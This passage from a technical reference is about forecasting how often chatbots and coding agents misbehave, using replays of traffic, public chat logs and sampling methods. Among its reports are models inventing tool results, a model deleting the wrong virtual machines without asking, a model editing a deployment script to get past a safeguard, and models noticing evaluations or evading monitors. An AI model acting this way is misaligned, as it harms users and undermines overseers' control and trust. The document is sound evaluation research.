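| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
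| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing a tool's results. The rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to the new model, so a developer relying on GPT-5.2's rate would have underestimated it. The forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

The simulation's worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It predicted that the rate would fall sharply from GPT-5.2's 11.0, when in fact it tripled. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the error, because a replay of 200,000 prefixes would have produced about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds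 to about three.

Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much a developer can rely on the method in its current form. That seems right, particularly when a simulation's results are reassuring.

### The preregistered tests

The researchers *preregistered* the GPT-5.4 study, meaning they published their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests before they saw the outcomes. This makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They predicted that the simulation would beat both the no-change baseline and Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misbehavior would appear above a set frequency.

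They scored each forecast by how surprising the number of cases in real traffic was, given the forecast rate, with less surprising numbers earning better scores. They then averaged the difference between two methods' scores over all behaviors. The p-value is the probability that this average would favor the simulation at least as much as it did if chance decided which method did better on each behavior.

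The simulation did not beat the no-change baseline. It scored better on 11 of 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three behaviors largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost more than half that amount on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favored the simulation. The result is this fragile partly because the scoring rule gives common behaviors far more weight than rare ones. For example, the forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affected the average.

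Williams and colleagues emphasize that the simulation was more accurate than the no-change baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It was more accurate for only 3 of the other 9. The first comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change will do badly on behaviors selected for having changed. It still shows that the simulation detects many real changes, which the baseline cannot do.

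The researchers first registered forecasts for the comparison with Challenging Prompts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, both of which had favored the simulation. They had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts incorrectly, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the results at each stage.

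| Stage | Against no change: behaviors won | p-value | Against Challenging Prompts: behaviors won | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release, the only ones that could have informed it, did not significantly beat either baseline. The researchers published all three stages, so readers can see how much the result depends on such corrections.

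Non-violent crime shows why the stress test was less accurate overall than the simulation. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt in this category, so the stress test forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. But the stress test was closer on harassment, where it forecast 47.6 and the real rate was 63.4.

A developer could combine the simulation with the no-change baseline by multiplying the old model's real rate by the relative change seen in simulation. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. This adjustment removes errors that affect both simulations equally, but it improves the forecast for only five of the nine kinds of disallowed content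 in the comparison and worsens it for the other four.

On the remaining hypothesis, the audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers also ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence, because calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behavior that they already knew about.

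### Separating the sources of error

Once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own, Williams and colleagues could split each forecast's error between the old conversations and the simulated environment by replaying the new traffic with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives a third rate, r(5.4 → 5.4), which links the forecast to the real rate:

forecast ÷ real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

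The left-hand bracket is the *prefix error*, since only the conversations differ, and the right-hand bracket is the *environment error*, since only the environment differs. The two errors can cancel. For example, the forecast will be exactly right by luck if old prefixes double the rate of a behavior and the simulated environment halves it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Since the two errors multiply, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and for part of the threefold error on emotional reliance. The latter is a little surprising, because encouraging reliance seems likely to depend on how the earlier conversation went.

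The researchers suspect the main cause was that they got the model's responses using different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. This explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, since how a model misuses a browser may well depend on how the software presents the browser to it. But the same setup produced a nearly perfect forecast for lying about tools, so it didn't spoil the forecasts for every behavior that involves tools.

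The environment was the main problem, which is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing what they ask. Still, this result comes from one transition between two fairly similar models, and the prefix error could be larger if a new model attracted new uses. That error also depends on which weeks the developer samples, since rates vary from week to week even under a single model.

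A developer can't calculate r(5.4 → 5.4) before GPT-5.4 has any traffic, but it can replay GPT-5.2's traffic with GPT-5.2 and compare the result with that model's real rate. For harassment, the replay gives 37.6 and the real rate is 56.0, so the researchers could have seen from this check that their simulation was missing about a third of cases. The check can't reveal a problem that affects only a behavior the old model doesn't have.

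### Whether the model recognizes a replay

Evaluation awareness, which can make measured rates too low, should be less common with prefixes from real conversations than with prompts written by researchers. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 traffic, replays of that traffic with GPT-5.2, and a set of ordinary evaluations. They measured three things:

- whether a separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the whole conversation, classified it as a test
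- whether the model's chain of thought said that it was in an alignment test
- whether the chain of thought showed *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
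| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulated conversations closely resemble real ones on all three measures, while ordinary evaluations do not. The classifier seems to have relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

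Nearly all of the 26.8% for scheming tests comes from one test, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of those runs. In the other scheming tests the rate ranged from 0% to 14%, with several at 0%. But the classifier recognized almost all of these as tests when asked, so a model can be capable of spotting a test without saying so in its reasoning.

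Models mentioned testing less often in the simulation than in real traffic. A forum reply to the announcement by Williams and colleagues suggests this may be because the simulation produced fewer of the surprises that tend to make models suspect a test, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since they last read it.

This experiment used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations, so the earlier responses in each prefix came from the same model. In a real forecast, an older model would have written those responses. The new model might distinguish them from its own by their style, and this comparison could not detect that.

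### Simulating an agent's tools

Replays are much harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or contact other services. The new model may issue commands that the old model never did, and the files and services may have changed since the original task. If the developer let the new model act on live systems, any harmful action the test is meant to detect, such as deleting data or leaking secrets, could do real damage.

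Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding tool, Codex. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote a plausible result. It had four aids:

- *The original run.* If the new model issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures such as a dropped connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
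- *The code as it was at the time.* The simulator can run many commands on a copy and report what actually happens.
- *A database of past tool calls and their results.* This provides examples of what each tool's output looks like.
- *Read-only access to network services.* The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real run with a simulated one that continued from the same point, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Each aid appeared to help separately, and combining them helped more.

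The researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might be better at telling simulated runs from real ones. Simulated runs could also look realistic but offer fewer temptations, and so produce the wrong rate of misbehavior. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 gives more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehavior were "just about, within error bars" of the rates in the real runs. The same setup predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

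### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI was already including replay estimates in its *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with each major model, while Williams and colleagues were testing the method. For the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI had the unreleased model respond to recent GPT-5.4 conversations. It has since also replayed public WildChat conversations, as a version of the method that outsiders could use.

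OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, applies some lessons from the study. It compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both simulations cancel out. It also publishes the environment error, which OpenAI measured by replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as deception. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of those for misaligned behavior were too large to be explained by chance.

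The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. On the Challenging Prompts for sexual content, the two models scored almost the same (94.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.8% for Sol), so data from Sol's real traffic could provide a clean comparison between the methods. However, OpenAI counted a change as significant if a change that large had less than a 10% chance of arising by luck, and it did not adjust for testing many behaviors. With ten behaviors and no real changes, we would expect about one false positive.

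OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this is only weakly reassuring unless the improved simulation now reproduces the behavior in a model known to have it.

The card's biggest weakness is that it doesn't check the previous forecasts. OpenAI says it had changed its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, and that it will prioritize such checks in future. Improving the simulation was sensible, but the comparison after release is the fifth step of the method and the main reason for outsiders to trust it. OpenAI could keep the comparison possible by rerunning the old graders on the new traffic, even if it also adopts better ones.

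Real usage provided a partial check on the replays of internal coding tasks. The replays predicted that Sol would take severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. When employees then used Sol, monitoring of their traffic found increases of a similar size. In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

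For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and its successor, Astra. The monitor flagged 73 severe actions by Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 by Astra (0.063%), a fall of 53%. Both models started from the same prefixes, so the gap can't come from a difference in the mix of tasks, and it is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one task, a safeguard allowed only the main version of the code to go live, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

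The card also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which makes the fall harder to interpret. These results are much less reassuring than those from GPT-5.2's chats. OpenAI points out that the original traffic came from a mix of models, and puts more weight on the judge, which mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge's answers are at best indirect evidence of what Astra noticed. Comparing Astra's own reasoning in real and simulated tasks would be more useful. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, severe flags still fell by about 57%, although this doesn't rule out cases where a model recognized the test without writing so.

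OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor relies on the chain of thought to identify misbehavior, so some of the fall could come from misbehavior that it missed. For this to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch a severe action by Astra as one by Sol. That seems unlikely for destructive actions such as deleting data, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognize without reading the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle deception, where an honest mistake and a deliberate one can look the same from the actions alone.

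## What outsiders can estimate from public chat logs

Replaying real conversations requires their text, which companies rarely share. Academics, regulators and safety organizations who want a usage-weighted rate therefore have to use conversations published with the users' consent. Most of this evidence comes from two collections of about a million conversations each, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. An outsider can calculate what share of the requests in them are of a given kind and multiply a benchmark score by that share, or replay the conversations with a newer model.

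### Who is in the logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering two free chatbots, running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a pop-up that the researchers could publish their chats. The team recorded about 1.04 million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. About three quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5.

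*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where anyone could try 25 different models or compare two of them side by side. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from about 210,000 IP addresses. Nearly half were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use.

Neither group of users closely resembles today's chatbot users. Zheng and colleagues describe most of theirs as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and they found batches of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted. Links to WildChat's chatbots circulated on Reddit, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that identified them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of WildChat's user messages, compared with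 0.16% in ShareGPT, another public collection of chats. A pop-up about publication probably put off people with confidential documents or private troubles, so WildChat may contain too few of their conversations and too many of the kind that anonymity attracts.

The two logs also differ in their mix of uses. Creative writing and similar assistance made up 62% of a sample of English conversations in WildChat, and coding only 7%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions were about coding and software. An evaluator could get very different reference distributions for 2023 depending on which log they used.

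Some of these problems are hard to correct. According to *RAW* (2026), the LMSYS release has no timestamps or user identifiers, so nobody can adjust for the date or check whether a few people sent most of the messages of a given kind. WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses, which identify users only roughly. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users, but still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset.

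A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes more recent OpenAI models. It is less helpful for studying misbehavior than its size suggests, because the public version omits conversations flagged as toxic (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026). It also has large spikes of repetitive, templated prompts for tasks like translation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how users' behavior changes over time, drops everything from September 2024 onward. Researchers sometimes filter the original WildChat too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000. This is reasonable for studying ordinary failures, but the sample cannot support any estimate for disallowed content.

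### Multiplying a benchmark score by real demand

The simpler method is the one that Yu and colleagues applied to self-harm and hate. Their formula is

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on the risks named in government regulations and company policies, and the shares from WildChat's moderation flags. For Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024, the result for sexual content is 0.194 × 5.93% = 1.15%. For violence and extremism it is 0.152 × 0.79% = 0.12%. (A table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results of these two categories, and so attributes the 1.15% to violence. The appendix has them the right way round.)

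The next table gives all four categories. Its last two columns show the same calculation using the shares of flagged conversations that Zheng and colleagues report for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Category | Not refused on the benchmark | Share in WildChat | Result per 100,000 | Share in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Result per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 | 3.40% | 659 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 | 0.95% | 144 |
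| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 | 0.36% | 18 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 | 0.09% | 2 |

Haiku failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but the weighted rates differ about a thousandfold because WildChat has more than 100 times as much flagged sexual content as flagged self-harm content. The categories rank in the same order whether the weights come from WildChat or LMSYS, and the results differ by at most a factor of about 2.6. The two logs' units don't quite match, since the LMSYS shares count conversations in which any message was flagged, including the model's own.

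Using ShareGPT instead would cut the figure for Haiku from 1.15% to about 0.016%, because only 0.08% of ShareGPT content was flagged as sexual. Yu and colleagues say they only want to show that even rough usage data can change how a benchmark is interpreted, not produce precise estimates. The calculation supports that point, but a regulator shouldn't quote 1.15% as Haiku's failure rate in use.

Yu and colleagues also write that the method preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, where the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same share, but not always for the total. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, refused 84.4% of all the benchmark's prompts, slightly more than Haiku's 82.7%. But its four weighted categories add up to a higher failure rate, about 2.0% against Haiku's 1.3%, because it refused fewer of the sexual prompts. Nearly the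 whole total comes from sexual content, so the category figures are more useful to anyone who cares more about extremism than about erotic stories.

### Whether benchmark prompts resemble real requests

The formula mainly assumes that a model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. This is doubtful partly because the category labels mean different things in the benchmark and the chat data. AIR 2024's prompts are mostly written by a language model and reviewed by people. The WildChat shares come from a moderation tool that looks for certain content, and its definition of violence covers any depiction of death or injury. Zheng and colleagues' examples of violent messages include both a story about a hanging and a question about how to kill a neighbor and get away with it. A model might continue the story but refuse the question, so its refusal rate for "violence"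 depends on the proportion of each kind of message.

Kaur compared two other benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Measured by shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among prompts within the benchmarks but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Measured by embeddings, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the user queries, so a developer can't approximate real use by combining them.

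Kaur limits the conclusion to ordinary use. These benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary questions and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Testing the formula's assumption requires an even narrower comparison, such as between the benchmark's self-harm prompts and real self-harm requests. Kaur's measurements don't settle whether the assumption holds, because a set of harmful prompts would look unlike a sample of coding questions even if it matched real harmful requests perfectly. The 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M would allow a first test, although only 863 of them were flagged for self-harm.

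WildChat allows a rough check because it contains the models' actual replies. Two versions of GPT-3.5 handled about 71% of its conversations, and Yu and colleagues' table includes both. Adding up the four categories gives predicted rates of about 3.3% and 3.8%, while the moderation tool flagged 5.2% of replies. An error of around 1.5-fold is respectable for such a crude method, but the test is lenient because the shares come from the same conversations as the replies, so the usage weights could hardly be wrong. The 5.2% also includes replies from GPT-4, which wrote about a quarter of the total.

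The formula leaves out harmful replies to harmless-looking messages, which may explain part of the shortfall. In April and May 2023, WildChat had more toxic replies than toxic user messages, so some toxic replies must have followed messages that no classifier had flagged.

The formula also assumes that demand is the same for every model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B contained a flagged user message, compared with 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Vicuna-33B produced flagged content in 95% of those conversations and Llama-2 in 6%. People who wanted explicit stories may well have settled on the model that would write them. If so, multiplying each model's failure rate by an average share of such requests understates how often a permissive model fails in real use. A few persistent users could also have produced the difference, and without user identifiers it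 is impossible to tell. Such users exist in WildChat, where 211 IP addresses account for 3,903 uses of a single prompt designed to get explicit writing from the model.

### Replaying WildChat with newer models

Replaying the conversations avoids the problem of matching labels, since the new model answers the real messages. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's researchers can test this method by replaying public chats and comparing the resulting estimates with their own traffic.

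Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. They graded these responses for the behaviors in their main study and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. At the average WildChat error, an estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a real rate of about 4 or about 24. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

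Estimates from public chat logs are too imprecise to show whether a rate rose by a third between two releases. But they can distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses from one that occurs once in 1,000, and outsiders often don't know even that much. Outsiders can use the no-change baseline, which assumes the new model's rate equals the old model's, only when a company publishes the old model's live rates.

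Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) ran a similar analysis on five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For each behavior, the models' ranking on WildChat agreed moderately well with their ranking in ChatGPT, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real rate, although nobody in 2023 was talking to a model that did this. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if the fault comes from the model and ordinary questions can trigger it.

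The predictions were much worse for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large for these behaviors as for the rest. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few enormous misses probably account for most of that figure, and the typical agentic error must be much smaller. We would still expect larger errors for agentic behaviors, because WildChat's conversations are short and give a model few occasions to misreport a long task. About two thirds of the sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of only a greeting.

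Even these six behaviors were measured in ChatGPT, not in a coding agent that edits files for an hour. Nobody has shown that such an agent's behavior can be predicted from a public log, and WildChat seems poorly suited to this.

### What an outsider still lacks

An outsider usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to judge behaviors such as deception. Both teams therefore repeated their analysis with the reasoning hidden from the grader. In the three-model study, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. In the five-model analysis, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealing uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. OpenAI's definition of a fabricated fact requires the model to have indicated in its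 reasoning that the statement was untrue, so an outsider must grade something slightly different.

Hiding the reasoning removes only one of OpenAI's advantages. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat responses with the same safety and sampling software that ChatGPT uses, whereas an outsider would normally use the API, which may lack the product's instructions, tools and filters. Such differences caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's own forecasts, so an outsider's error could well be larger than 2.44. A fair test would be for an outsider to run the whole procedure through the API and publish the estimates, and for OpenAI to score them.

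The difference in sampling unit is easier to fix. The replays used one response from each WildChat conversation, whereas OpenAI's production sample gives long conversations more weight. An outsider who wants a rate per response could sample WildChat by message too. About 38,000 WildChat conversations (3.7%) go beyond ten turns, so there are plenty of long ones to sample.

It is also unclear how well the method works for other companies' models. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues point out that the dataset may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Anthropic or Google could check this by replaying WildChat with their own models and comparing the results with their own traffic. They would need to publish only the size of the errors and could keep the conversations private.

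### Agreement with a synthetic stress test

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of behaviors. They then compared the results with Petri scores from *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Petri is Anthropic's tool for stress-testing models in invented multi-turn conversations. It tests for serious problems such as deception, undermining human oversight and attempts at self-preservation.

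Eleven models appeared in both sets, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. The order was the same for 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising because one method uses mostly short, everyday chats from 2023 and 2024, while the other uses elaborate scenarios designed to provoke rare failures.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Tests on WildChat may measure a general tendency toward safe behavior that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. In that case, testing on everyday chats would tell us something about dangers that never appear in them. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common failures, such as making things up, complying too readily or handling uncertainty badly. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about sabotage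 or deception.

The cautious explanation seems more likely, partly because the most frequent behaviors can easily dominate an overall score. Release dates could also contribute. Both sets of scores show similar trends over time, and any two measures that improve with newer models will both rank newer models above older ones. Researchers could test this by comparing only models released within a few months of each other. They could also check whether the WildChat ranking still matches Petri's when Petri's score includes only the serious behaviors.

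There are also smaller reasons for caution. Some of the points in Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they were. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

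Even if the rankings matched perfectly, an outsider still wouldn't know the rates. Every model could misbehave a thousand times as often in Petri's scenarios as in everyday chats, and the order could still be the same. Agreement between the rankings is some evidence that one model is better behaved than another, but an outsider can't use it to estimate how often either one misbehaves.

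## Behavior too rare to appear in a sample of traffic

Replaying conversations measures only behavior that occurs in the replay, and some of the worst failures may be too rare to appear. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in 10 million. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily, but a sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues give this rate as an example of one their simulation would probably miss. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require about 30 million conversations.

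### What a clean sample rules out

A sample with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n responses without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n (the *rule of three*). For example, zero failures in 100,000 responses puts this limit at about 3 per 100,000. The true rate could still be one in a million, one in a billion or zero, and the sample provides almost no evidence about which.

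The limit also depends on what share of failures the grader catches. If it catches half, the same clean result rules out only rates above 6 per 100,000.

An audit for unknown kinds of misbehavior usually needs more than one case of each kind, because a single odd response is easy to overlook. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their audit of real traffic to be nearly certain of finding it. They assumed that there would be at most 10 new kinds, and that the audit would find any kind with at least 10 cases in the sample. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one kind, or 0.5% for each. A behavior that averages 20 cases per sample has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With roughly 700,000 sampled conversations, the threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations.

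The audit found nothing new, so if the assumptions hold, GPT-5.4 probably had no new kind of misbehavior more common than the threshold. Rarer misbehavior could still occur often. In a product that gives a billion responses a day, a behavior just under the threshold would occur nearly 29,000 times a day. GPT-5.2 produced extremist content at a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 responses, which is below the threshold, so a similar audit could have missed it if nobody had known to look for it.

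The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the audit catches every behavior with 10 or more cases. Ten cases are about one response in 70,000, and the only evidence that the audit can find a new behavior is that it retrospectively detected calculator hacking, which was much more common. If the audit can't detect some subtle kind of deception at all, the threshold puts no limit on how common that deception is.

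Kaur asks how much a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should sway an evaluator who is unsure whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. A clean result favors the lower rate, but doubling the odds in its favor takes about 1.4/p independent trials. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that is feasible, so a clean result can't double the odds when p is below about 1.4 per 100,000. If the candidate rates are 1 and 0.5 per million, for example, 100,000 trials would come back clean about 90% of the time at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one, so a clean result is barely evidence for either.

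The ceiling of 100,000 looks low for a large developer, given that OpenAI graded 700,000 conversations. A sample of that size lowers the boundary to about 0.2 per 100,000. But the boundary falls only in proportion to the sample size, and a behavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still be far below it.

Kaur suggests looking for more informative tests instead of larger ones. Suppose a team of attackers would get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to raise the odds as much at a failure rate of 0.1%. The attack test is a good way to decide whether a model is dangerous in the hands of an attacker, but it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

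### Sampling more where failures are likely

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides traffic into groups, samples some groups more heavily than their share of use, and then weights each group's results by its actual share. Williams and colleagues propose this as an extension of deployment simulation.

For the invented chatbot from the start of this reference, a uniform sample of 100,000 responses contains about 100 from long conversations with distressed users. At a conditional rate of 2%, the expected number of cases of the behavior among those 100 is two, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. If the evaluator instead draws 50,000 responses from that context, they should contain about 1,000 cases. Dividing 1,000 by 50,000 gives the conditional rate of 2%, and multiplying that by the usage weight of 0.001 gives the correct contribution to the marginal rate, 2 per 100,000.

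The evaluator has learned a lot about distressed users but little about the overall rate. The table compares three ways of dividing 100,000 responses, with standard errors per 100,000. In the middle column, the other 50,000 responses come from coding help and everyday questions in proportion to their use.

| | Uniform sample | Half from distressed users | Best split for the marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
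| Responses from distressed users | 100 | 50,000 | 3,700 |
| Expected cases among them | 2 | 1,000 | 74 |
| Standard error of their contribution | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Standard error of the marginal rate | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Giving half the sample to distressed users nearly eliminates the error in their contribution, but it halves the sample of coding help and everyday questions, which together account for 1.4 of the 3.4 cases per 100,000. The best split for estimating the marginal rate takes only about 3,700 responses from distressed users. An evaluator who wants to study what goes wrong in those conversations should still take many more.

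As with any fixed category, the evaluator has to know beforehand that the context exists, but in this case they also have to know that failures are likely in it. Picking out conversations from that context before grading them may be a lot of work, since finding 50,000 responses in a context with a usage weight of 0.1% means sorting through about 50 million. The usage weight also has to be accurate, because drawing more cases can't correct an error in it.

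*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that sorting the traffic with a poor classifier makes a stratified estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it. The evaluator must still sample the traffic that the classifier labeled ordinary, and that sample can miss rare cases. If the classifier misses 10% of the distressed users, those users contribute 0.2 cases per 100,000, but a sample of 50,000 ordinary-looking responses would contain only about 0.1 of these cases on average, so the evaluator would usually see none.

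Evaluators don't always need a list of contexts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content platform where safety models give each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. Each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The score decides only which items get reviewed, so a harmless item with a high score doesn't raise the estimate. The same approach could work for conversations, including kinds that nobody has named, as long as the risk model gives them high scores. A violation with a very low score would rarely enter the sample, and when it did, its large weight could make that day's estimate jump.

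### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

A model can also fail only rarely on a given message. Its output is partly random, so someone who sends the same message thousands of times may get one harmful answer and refusals the rest of the time. Drawing more conversations from a risky context doesn't make that answer more likely in each one.

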